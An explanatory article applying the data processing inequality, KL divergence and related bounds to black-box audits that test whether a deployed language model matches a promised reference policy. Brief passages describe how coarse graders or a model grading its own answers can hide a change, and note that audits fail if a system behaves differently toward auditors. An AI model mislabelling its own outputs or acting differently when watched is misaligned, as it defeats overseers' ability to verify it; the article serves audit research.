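# The data processing inequality as a limit on black-box audits of AI systems

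## Policies, audits and what an auditor sees

In a black-box audit of an AI system, the auditor can question the system and study its outputs but cannot look inside it. Regulators, researchers and customers carry out such audits, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Often the auditor wants to know whether the system that answers behaves like the one the provider promised. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits how well anyone can tell the two apart, because no processing of the outputs before they reach the auditor can increase the difference between the two systems. To calculate this limit, we need to describe each model in terms of probabilities and measure how far the two descriptions differ.

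### A language model as a policy

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software that runs the model draws the next token at random from them. One setting, the temperature *T*, controls how random the draw is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the rule: a token *i* with logit $z_i$ comes out with probability

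$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with logits 2 and 0. The first has probability 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution, making the more likely token even more likely. In one scenario of *Betting against the simulator* (2026), where the prompts ask a model for a colour, this kind of sharpening raises the most frequent colour's share of replies from 23% to 44%.

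The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. So for every prompt *x*, the system has a fixed probability π(*y* | *x*) of producing each response *y*. The function π is the system's *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function that assigns probabilities to an agent's next action, given the history of the interaction. For a chatbot, the history is the conversation and the action is the next message. For a model that operates software, the action may be a tool call, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses the distribution over tool calls as a model's fingerprint.

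A policy belongs to the whole system that answers. It depends on the model's weights (the numbers set by training), but also on settings such as the temperature and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the provider puts before every conversation. Honest providers vary these settings, usually without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for catching providers that substitute one model for another. Two providers can therefore run identical weights and still have different policies, so a difference between policies is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

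### Why auditors compare policies

An auditor usually has one policy in mind, the *reference policy*, and suspects that another, the *changed policy*, may be running in its place. The most obvious reason for suspicion is that a provider can save money by switching. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that bills for a model with 405 billion weights but answers with one of 70 billion, or with a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Heavy traffic can also lead a provider to make the same swap without intending to cheat. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which software sends prompts) with the Llama weights that Meta had released, and found that 11 served a different distribution of responses.

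Unofficial resellers raise the same worry. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. They treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they do not extend the failure rate to the other 14 services.

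Providers also change their models openly or by accident. A developer who has built a product on a model doesn't want surprises from an update. A model can also change after a regulator has checked it once, although the regulator assumes, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, that it stays the same. Three times in 2025, users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Two of these changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

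The reference can also be a different model that the auditor already trusts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a category of models that are "similarly safe or safer". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code need not publish summaries of their safety documents for such a model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they may skip independent external evaluation if they can show, partly through comparable benchmark results, that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies. This comparison is harder to define than the other two because a safe model may differ from the reference in many harmless ways. The auditor therefore can't reasonably require the policies to be equal and has to decide which differences matter.

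### What "black-box" covers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access gives auditors access to the whole system, including the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. Grey-box access gives them a limited view of the internals.

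Papers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins, particularly when it includes log-probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to candidate next tokens, and some providers return them along with the text. Casper and colleagues class sampling probabilities as grey-box information, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) describes a "logprob-enabled black-box interface". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" to mean possession of server logs and records of tool calls. The broad sense of "black-box" suits an argument about outputs because it covers everything returned in answer to a query, including log-probabilities, and nothing else.

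Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this depends on the developer's discretion. Casper and colleagues think it is too little for a rigorous audit, mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an audit needs, but also sees real merits in it, because the evidence concerns the specific system under audit and the method works whatever the system's internals. These positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The 2024 paper also claims that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the system treats an auditor like any other user.

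### From prompt to verdict

An audit is a chain of steps. The auditor sends a prompt, and the system draws a response from its policy. An *interface* turns the response into what the auditor observes. After some number of observations, the auditor gives a verdict, which is usually either to flag the system or to pass it.

Formally, the interface is a channel, a fixed rule that gives the probability *W*(*z* | *y*) that the auditor observes *z* when the response is *y*. If the auditor reads the response itself, *z* is *y*. If a human grader labels the response and sometimes makes mistakes, the rule is random. In both cases, the auditor sees *z* with probability $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,W(z \mid y)$. The auditor can impose the interface as well as the provider. An auditor who receives complete texts but keeps only a count of safe answers has chosen a coarse interface, and loses the same information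 as if the provider had withheld the texts and reported only the count.

From coarse to fine, the common interfaces are these:

- One benchmark total. The auditor gets a single number for a whole set of prompts. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured 83.82% accuracy for Gemini-2.5-flash through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. For a gap of that size the crudest interface is good enough.
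- A pass/fail label per response. A checker marks each answer as right or wrong, or as safe or harmful. Gao and colleagues warn that a test built on such a checker may register no difference at all between two policies that do differ.
- A score from 0 to 1. A grader, often another language model, rates each response, for instance for how harmful it is. Cutting the scale at a threshold turns the score back into a label.
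- Text. The auditor reads what an ordinary user would read. *API-TAIL* works from text alone, and one of its audits, with 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in provider charges.
- Text with log-probabilities. Along with each token the auditor gets the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates for that position.

Only some endpoints return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. In a March 2025 survey, Cai and colleagues list 20 for both OpenAI and DeepSeek and none for Anthropic or Mistral. Providers have a reason to withhold them. After researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full output distribution through a related setting, several large providers removed or restricted that setting. More recently, *Auditing Provenance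 Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports usable values from two GPT-4o models and from none of the other closed endpoints tested.

An auditor who receives log-probabilities has to count them as part of the response *y*, because they are not a function of the text. They also vary between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues treat the returned numbers as random draws too.

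### A running example with four responses

Suppose a system can answer a single prompt about a dangerous chemical in only four ways. Two of the answers, A and B, are harmful. The other two are safe and read alike, but one contains a hidden marker, a regularity in the wording that a reader would not notice. Some providers watermark their text with such markers, skewing the choice of tokens so that they can recognise the text later. Gao and colleagues count undisclosed watermarks among the changes that an audit should catch.

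| Response | Reference policy | Changed policy | Log-ratio | Reference probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, plain | 0.45 | 0.81 | −0.588 | −0.2645 |
| Safe, hidden marker | 0.45 | 0.09 | +1.609 | +0.7242 |
| Harmful A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.4597 |

Both policies produce a safe answer with probability 0.90. They differ only in the marker, which appears in half of the safe answers under the reference policy and in one in ten under the changed policy.

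The last two columns work out the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio measures how strongly a single response favors *P* over *Q*. A marked answer is five times as likely under the reference policy, which is strong evidence for that policy. A plain safe answer is 1.8 times as likely under the changed policy, so it is evidence for the changed policy. A harmful answer is equally likely under both and favors neither. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over responses drawn from *P*. Here KL(reference ‖ changed) = 0.460 nats, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With more than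 one prompt, the auditor computes the divergence for each prompt and averages over a stated distribution of prompts to get the *policy divergence*.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(changed ‖ reference) is only 0.331 nats, because it averages over responses from the changed policy, which rarely gives the marked answers that distinguish the two policies. KL(reference ‖ changed) is more useful to an auditor who must keep false accusations below a fixed rate, because it determines how quickly the chance of missing a change falls as responses accumulate.

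KL divergence can also be infinite. If the changed policy never produced the marker, the second row would divide 0.45 by zero, and a single marked answer would prove that the changed policy was not running. Ordinary language model settings can create this situation. Softmax gives every token some probability, but many providers remove unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes any response that needs one of them impossible. An infinite divergence may still be hard to detect, because the missing responses could have a total probability of only one in ten thousand under the reference policy, and an auditor could wait a long time to see one.

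*Total variation* does not have this problem. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it always lies between 0 and 1. If the cutoff removes responses with total probability 0.0001 and scales up the rest in proportion, the total variation is 0.0001. In the four-response example, the policies differ most in the probability that the marker appears, so the total variation is 0.45 − 0.09 = 0.36.

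This number determines the smallest possible sum of an auditor's two error probabilities. A *false alarm* is flagging a system that still runs the reference policy, and a *miss* is passing one that runs the changed policy. The *power* of an audit is one minus the probability of a miss. Suppose the auditor sees one full response, including the marker, and flags the system whenever the answer is safe and plain. The probability of a false alarm is then 0.45 and that of a miss is 0.19, for a sum of 0.64. No other rule achieves a smaller sum, because the minimum is one minus the total variation. An auditor who passes every system without looking has a sum of 1, because the probability of a false alarm is 0 and that of a miss is 1.

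So one response is weak evidence for an accusation, and real audits collect many. *API-TAIL* used 200 responses per audit on endpoints for two open models. It flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly answered a tenth of the requests with another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested, which varied in the models involved and in how the auditor sent the requests. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, running on the developer's own platform.

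## The inequality, its proof and its premises

In the four-response example, the auditor read each answer in full, including the marker. Most auditors see less, and the data processing inequality limits how much of the difference between the two policies they can still observe.

Take a single prompt. Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities that the reference policy and the changed policy give to response *y*, and send both policies through the same interface *W*. Write $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ for the distributions of the auditor's observation *z* under the two policies. The inequality is

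$$\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The right-hand side is the policy divergence for this prompt, and the left-hand side is the *observed divergence*. The inequality holds for every pair of policies and every interface, including when *P* and *Q* are swapped. Averaging both sides over a fixed distribution of prompts extends it to an audit with many prompts.

Further analysis of the observations can't get round the limit, because the analysis is itself another interface. For endpoints that return only text, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of deployed models, proposes converting each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and scoring whether it lies closer to one framing of a topic or to a rival framing. The score may be much easier to work with than the text, but it is a function of the text, so the KL divergence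 between two systems' scores can't exceed the KL divergence between their texts.

### Proof

The proof needs two facts about KL divergence. One is that it is never negative. Since $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive *t*,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y P(y)\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}-1\right)\le 0,$$

where the sums run over the responses that *P* can produce.

The other fact is the chain rule. Suppose each policy generates a pair of random quantities, *A* and *B*. The probability of a pair is $P(a)P(b\mid a)$, the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging gives

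$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{AB}\,\|\,Q_{AB})=\mathrm{KL}(P_A\,\|\,Q_A)+\sum_a P(a)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{B\mid a}\,\|\,Q_{B\mid a}).$$

So the divergence of the pair is the divergence of *A* plus the average divergence that remains in *B* once *A* is known. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists the chain rule and the data processing inequality among its standard facts. For two language models, the chain rule implies that the divergence between whole responses is the sum, over token positions, of the average divergence between the models' next-token distributions.

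Now let the pair consist of the response and the observation, and expand its divergence in both orders. With the response first, the expansion is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ plus zero. The zero appears because, for any given response, the observation comes from the same rule *W* whichever policy is running. With the observation first, the expansion is the observed divergence plus a remainder. Both expansions equal the divergence of the same pair, so

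$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}_{\text{policy}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)}_{\text{observed}}+\underbrace{\sum_z P_Z(z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid z)\big)}_{\text{discarded}}.$$

Here $P(y\mid z)=P(y)W(z\mid y)/P_Z(z)$ is the probability, under the reference policy, that the response was *y* given that the auditor saw *z*. The remainder is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative, and dropping it gives the inequality.

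### Discarded divergence and sufficient statistics

The equation is more useful than the inequality because it gives the exact size of the loss. That loss, the *discarded divergence*, is the evidence that a colleague with the full response could still extract after the auditor had extracted everything from the observation. Ghurye (1968) proved the equation for general probability spaces in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*.

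An interface discards no information that distinguishes *P* from *Q* when $P(\cdot\mid z)$ and $Q(\cdot\mid z)$ are the same distribution for every observation $z$ that can occur under the reference policy. The observation is then a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the auditor has it, the rest of the response has no bearing on which policy is running. An interface can merge two responses without loss only if they have the same log-ratio. *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) explains that the log-ratio is itself a sufficient statistic for any pair of policies. In the four-response example, the log-ratio takes only three values because the two harmful answers share one, so an auditor who received one of three symbols instead of the text could tell the policies apart equally well.

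Sufficiency depends on the pair of policies as well as on the interface. Suppose the changed policy left the marker unchanged and doubled the rate of harmful answers, with probabilities 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The policy divergence would be 0.037 nats, and a plain safe/harmful label would preserve all of it. The same label would preserve none of the divergence if only the marker changed. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect therefore can't rate an interface as good or bad in general.

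### Origins, and a second theorem with the same name

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence in *On Information and Sufficiency* (1951). Verdú describes their aim as extending Claude Shannon's measures of information to arbitrary sets of outcomes, and they intended to use the divergence in the theory of sufficient statistics. They regarded the equality condition as its most important property, but they omitted the requirement that the divergence be finite. Suppose the changed policy never gives harmful answer B, and the interface reports only whether the response was B. The policy divergence and the observed divergence are then both infinite, and in that sense equal, although the interface hides the marker completely. Subtracting one infinity from the other is meaningless, so the discarded divergence must be taken from the last term of the equation above.

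A blog post, *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), works through an example from the end of the 1951 paper that closely resembles an audit. An observer wants to know whether four categories are equally likely or have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, but learns only which of two groups an observation fell into. The divergence of the equal distribution from the unequal one is 0.239 nats. Grouping the first two categories against the last two preserves 0.223 nats, while grouping the second category against the other three preserves 0.006. Both groupings give the observer a single yes-or-no answer, so the number of possible outputs is a poor measure of an interface's value.

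Imre Csiszár later extended the result to a large family of divergences that includes total variation. Therefore, a coarser interface can't lower the smallest possible sum of an auditor's two error probabilities either.

The name "data processing inequality" often refers to a different theorem, about mutual information. *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (Teixidó-Bonfill, 2022), a paper on quantum measurement, proves both theorems. The *mutual information* $I(U;Y)$ is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of *U* and *Y* and the distribution they would have if independent. If *U* influences *Z* only through *Y*, then $I(U;Z)\le I(U;Y)$. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to show that a model's output cannot carry more information about the correct answer than its input does.

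To use mutual information, an auditor would have to define *U* as the identity of the running policy and would need a prior probability that the provider has made the change. In the four-response example, a full response carries 0.092 nats of information about *U* if that prior is 0.5, and 0.003 if it is 0.01. The mutual information can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693, however different the policies are. The KL divergence is 0.460 whatever the prior, so a regulator and a provider can agree on it even if they disagree about how common cheating is.

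*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument that doesn't use divergences and instead starts from what a decision maker can do with the data. An auditor who holds the full response can always run it through the interface and then follow whatever rule an auditor with the coarser view would have followed. The best result available from the full response is therefore at least as good as the best result from the coarser view. The argument still works if the auditor may use only some rules, as long as the restriction concerns how verdicts depend on the true state of affairs. A cap on the false-alarm rate is such a restriction, so a coarser interface can't raise power under that cap. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work. They matter here because a good summary, though it adds no evidence, can help an auditor use the evidence in ten thousand answers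 they have no time to read.

### The four responses through different interfaces

The table gives the observed and discarded divergence, in nats, for five interfaces between the four-response system and its auditor.

| Interface | Observed | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.460 | 0 |
| Safe/harmful label | 0 | 0.460 |
| Label, plus a marker detector that is right 70% of the time | 0.049 | 0.411 |
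| Label, plus a perfect marker detector | 0.460 | 0 |
| Marker present or absent, with no label | 0.447 | 0.012 |

Both policies give a safe answer with probability 0.90, so the safe/harmful label has the same distribution under each. Any sequence of labels is therefore equally likely under the changed policy and the reference policy, and no number of queries can distinguish them by labels alone. The discarded term contains all the evidence missing from the labels. Among safe answers, the difference in marker rates gives a divergence of 0.511 nats. Safe answers make up 90% of the total, so the term equals 0.9 × 0.511, which is the full 0.460 nats.

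Now add a detector that examines each safe answer and reports whether the marker is present, with a 30% chance of being wrong either way. Under the reference policy, the auditor sees "safe, marker reported" with probability 0.45 and "safe, no marker reported" with probability 0.45. Under the changed policy, the probability of a reported marker is 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.306, and that of a safe answer without one is 0.594. The harmful label keeps its probability of 0.10 and contributes nothing. The observed divergence is

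$$0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.306}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.594}\approx 0.049,$$

or about a tenth of the policy divergence. The auditor has gone from no evidence to a little, and enough queries can now reveal the change.

The last row shows that a single well-chosen bit can lose only a little information. The loss occurs because the bit merges plain safe answers, which are evidence for the changed policy, with harmful answers, which are evidence for neither. Total variation is 0.36 for both the full response and the bit, so it doesn't reflect this loss. Verdú gives a similar counterexample to show that an interface can preserve total variation without being sufficient. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2023), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, prove that a suitable bit per response raises the number of responses needed by at most a logarithmic factor. But finding the right bit requires knowing both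 policies, and an auditor usually knows at most one.

### Noisy labels and the strong form

The basic inequality allows an interface to preserve everything. When an interface adds noise, there is often a tighter limit, known as a strong data processing inequality. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, define a contraction coefficient for each interface, which is the largest fraction of the KL divergence that it can preserve for any pair of distributions. For a two-valued label that the interface flips at random with probability *f*, the coefficient is

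$$(1-2f)^2,$$

a result that they trace to Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács in 1976. The interface can't preserve more than this fraction of the mutual information either.

The marker detector has *f* = 0.3, so it can preserve at most 0.4² = 0.16 of the divergence in the marker. Among safe answers, the two policies' marker rates are 50% and 10% before the detector and 50% and 34% after it. The divergence falls from 0.511 to 0.054 nats, which is 11% of the original. The detector comes close to the 16% limit only when the two policies are nearly alike. If the rates before the detector were 50% and 49%, it would preserve almost exactly 16%.

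An auditor can reverse a label that is always wrong, so it preserves all the information, but a label that is wrong half the time preserves none. The formula assumes that the detector reads each response once, with an independent random error. An auditor who receives only the label is limited to that reading, but one who has the text and can run the detector three times, with independent errors, could take the majority reading. The majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, which raises the limit to 32%.

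The coefficient is less informative about interfaces that merge responses without adding noise. For example, the safe/harmful label has a coefficient of 1 because it preserves the whole divergence between policies that differ only in their rate of harmful answers, yet it cannot detect a change in the marker.

### Four premises of an application

The theorem asks very little. Using it to limit what a particular auditor can learn about a particular deployed system takes four premises:

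1. Both policies meet the same interface. The rule *W* can't depend on which policy is running. A human grader who knows which model wrote an answer may be more lenient with one than with the other, and blind grading removes that risk.
2. The interface is the auditor's only source of evidence about the system. Teixidó-Bonfill models processing as a box with access to nothing except its input and a source of randomness. If the auditor also times the responses, the observation is the label together with the time, and a bound calculated from labels alone no longer applies.
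3. The divergence is an average over the prompts that the auditor actually asks. Suppose the two policies differ only on the prompt about the dangerous chemical. If that prompt makes up one in a hundred of the auditor's questions, the policy divergence is 0.0046 nats. It is 0.460 if the auditor asks nothing else, and zero if the auditor never asks it. When earlier observations guide the choice of prompts, the average has to take those choices into account.
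4. The policy does not change between the audit and use. The observed divergence concerns the system that answered the auditor, which may not be the one that answers the public a month later.

The proof relies on the premises about the interface. In the expansion that starts with the response, one term is zero only because both policies share *W*, and the bound covers only what the auditor sees through *W*. If the premises about prompts and later changes fail, the inequality still holds for the prompts and system in the audit, but it may be irrelevant to the deployment the auditor cares about.

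### A model that grades itself

Suppose a provider has the audited model label its own answers instead of paying for a separate grader, and the auditor sees only the labels. The reference model and the changed model answer the chemical prompt identically, and a tenth of the answers are harmful. The reference model labels every answer correctly, but the changed model labels half of its harmful answers as safe. The auditor therefore sees a harmful label 10% of the time from the reference model and 5% of the time from the changed model, an observed divergence of 0.021 nats. The policy divergence between the answers is zero, so the inequality appears to fail.

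What has failed is the premise of a shared interface. If the reference policy passes through $W_P$ and the changed policy through $W_Q$, the zero in the proof becomes the average divergence between the two interfaces, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)\le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\sum_y P(y)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(W_P(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,W_Q(\cdot\mid y)\big).$$

In the example, the added term is 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069 nats, and the observed 0.021 is well below it. An auditor can reach the same figure by treating the label as part of the response. The original inequality then holds unchanged, because the model does the grading and so a difference in grading is a difference in policy.

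Self-grading can also hide a change. Suppose the changed model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and again labels half of them as safe. The auditor now sees a harmful label 10% of the time from either model, so the observed divergence is zero. A fixed outside grader that made no mistakes would have preserved a divergence of 0.037 nats, and even one that mislabelled 30% of the answers at random would have preserved 0.003 nats.

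## How many queries, and what one bit or a bounded score can reveal

The grader that mislabelled 30% of its answers left the auditor an observed divergence of only 0.003 nats. That is small but not zero, and evidence accumulates. If the auditor sends the same prompt *n* times in fresh sessions, the responses are independent. By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole record is then *n* times the divergence of one observation. Stein's lemma turns this total into an error probability. Fix the false-alarm rate at any level between 0 and 1, and let the auditor use the best test at that level. As *n* grows, the miss probability falls roughly as

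$$\text{miss}\;\approx\;e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)},$$

where $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ are again the distributions of the auditor's observation under the reference policy and the changed policy.

To see why, suppose the auditor adds up the log-ratios of the observations and passes the system if the total is at least *t*, a threshold set slightly below *n* times the divergence. Under the reference policy the total stays close to its average, *n* times the divergence, so false alarms are rare. A miss occurs when the changed policy produces a record with a total of at least *t*. Every such record is at least $e^t$ times as likely under the reference policy as under the changed one. Since these records together have probability at most 1 under the reference policy, the miss probability is at most $e^{-t}$.

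No test can do much better, and the reason is the data processing inequality. A verdict is itself an observation, with only two values. If the false-alarm rate is α and the miss probability is β, the divergence between the two policies' verdicts can't exceed the divergence of the record:

$$(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}+\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\;\le\;n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z).$$

By Stein's lemma, the number of observations needed for a 1% miss probability is roughly ln 100 (about 4.6) divided by the observed divergence. In the four-response example, this is about 10 full responses or about 95 observations through the noisy marker detector, while no number of safe/harmful labels is enough. Detecting a doubling of the harmful answers would take about 1,300 responses with the error-prone grader and about 125 with a faultless one.

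An auditor who instead fixes the miss probability and wants a 1% false-alarm rate needs about ln(100) / KL(changed ‖ reference) responses. For full responses, this divergence is 0.331 nats, so the auditor needs about 14.

### Why the first estimate is too low

Stein's lemma gives these estimates only to first order as *n* grows, and the terms it omits are large in an audit of ordinary size. Suppose the auditor of the four-response system collects ten responses and counts the marked answers, which preserves nearly all of the divergence. Flagging the system when three or fewer responses carry the marker gives a miss probability of 0.9%, matching the estimate, but also flags 27% of unchanged systems. Flagging it only when at most one does lowers the false alarm rate to 2.3% but raises the miss probability to 23%. To keep false alarms below 5% and misses below 1%, the auditor needs 21 responses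 and flags the system when five or fewer carry the marker.

| What the auditor sees | Observed divergence (nats) | Stein estimate for 1% misses | Minimum for 5% false alarms and 1% misses | Sufficient for the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.460 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Label and noisy marker detector | 0.049 | 95 | 86 | about 160 |
| Safe/harmful label | 0 | never | never | never |

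The minimum in the table comes from applying the data processing inequality to the verdict. No test can succeed with fewer observations. The last column shows what a good test achieves.

The gap widens when the auditor must keep false accusations very rare. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, analyze 50 observations that are positive 60% of the time under one hypothesis and 25% under the other. Stein's lemma gives a miss probability of about one in a million. The best test's actual miss probability is one in a thousand at a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, and almost one in ten at a rate of 0.006%.

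A known correction, due to Volker Strassen, adds the next terms:

$$\ln(\text{miss})\approx -n\,\mathrm{KL}-\sqrt{n}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\tfrac12\ln n.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log-ratio under the reference policy, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α. At α = 5% it is −1.645, so the middle term raises the miss probability. For full responses in the running example, the corrected formula gives 26 responses, slightly more than needed. The formula fails at very small false-alarm rates. In the strictest case that Lungu and Kontoyiannis tabulate, it gives a value of 84 for a probability, which cannot exceed 1. For such rates they recommend a different expansion, in which both error probabilities shrink together, and it gives 0.083 where the true value is 0.098. An auditor who knows both distributions can instead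 compute the error probabilities exactly or simulate them.

### How far a small divergence can move a score

Sample size is one use of a divergence. Another is to limit what a change could have done. Suppose a provider can show that an update changed the policy by no more than 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation between two distributions by their KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

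The square root of 0.01 is 0.10, so the update can't have changed the probability of a refusal, a harmful answer or any other event by more than 0.10. The same limit applies to the mean of any score from 0 to 1, including scores from graders that nobody has built yet. If an interface flags each response with probability equal to its score, the overall probability of a flag equals the mean score. Since a flag is an event, the update can't have changed that probability by more than 0.10.

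Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a proof that relies on data processing. Take two flag rates *p* and *q* first. The KL divergence between them can be written as an integral, and since *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than ¼,

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)=\int_q^p\frac{p-x}{x(1-x)}\,dx\;\ge\;4\int_q^p(p-x)\,dx=2(p-q)^2.$$

For general distributions, we can choose the event whose probability differs most between them. A bit that reports whether this event happened is an interface, so the divergence between the full responses is at least the divergence between the bits. The divergence between the bits is in turn at least twice the squared total variation.

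The bound is loose when flags are rare, because *x*(1 − *x*) is then far below ¼. If 1% of responses are harmful under the reference policy and the divergence is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a harmful rate of up to 11% after the update. A refined version, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends for small rates, lowers the limit to 5.8%. The textbook adds that the exact limit has no formula but can be computed numerically. Here it is 4.4%. The exact limit is worth computing for harms that auditors hope to find at rates near zero.

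If 0.02 nats is an average over many prompts, then 0.10 limits the average shift and not the shift on each prompt. The whole divergence might come from one prompt in a hundred, where it would be 2 nats. At that point Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation of at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. Canonne calls the bound "totally and utterly useless" above 2 nats and prefers one by Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber:

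$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}}.$$

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation is 0.93. It stays below 1 for every finite divergence, so the two error probabilities cannot both be zero. This bound crosses Pinsker's at 1.594 nats, as *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes. Pinsker's is tighter below that point, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above it.

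The divergence of the record grows with every response, so it becomes large in any long audit. If a benchmark's pass rate moves from 50% to 55% and both error probabilities must be at most 1%, Pinsker's inequality shows that the auditor needs at least 383 answers, and Bretagnolle–Huber raises this to 643. If the errors must be below one in a million, Pinsker's bound rises only to 398, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound rises to about 2,470. Both are lower bounds, and the actual requirement at 1% is around 2,150 answers.

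None of this works in reverse. An unchanged mean score is poor evidence that the policy is unchanged. A grader might give every response from the reference policy 0.5, but give half of the changed policy's responses 0 and the other half 1. The means agree, yet a single score can tell the policies apart. A small total variation also does not imply a small KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives some response 1% of the time, the changed policy gives it one time in a million, and both give a single other response the rest of the time. The total variation is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.082 nats. If the changed policy instead gives the first response one time in a trillion, the total variation hardly changes but the divergence rises to 0.220 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability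 distributions of different dimensions* (2022) bounds KL from above, but it has to assume that the ratio of the two probabilities stays between known limits, which an auditor of a closed system can seldom verify.

### One bit does not mean one bit of divergence

A pass/fail label is one bit, or 0.693 nats, and it is tempting to conclude that it can't preserve more than 0.693 nats of divergence. This is a mistake. Suppose a provider has trained a model to answer a secret question with an agreed phrase, and a checker flags the phrase. The flag rate is 99% under the reference policy and 1% under the changed policy. The divergence is

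$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 4.5\text{ nats},$$

more than six times the supposed cap. One flag is enough for a verdict with a 1% chance of error either way.

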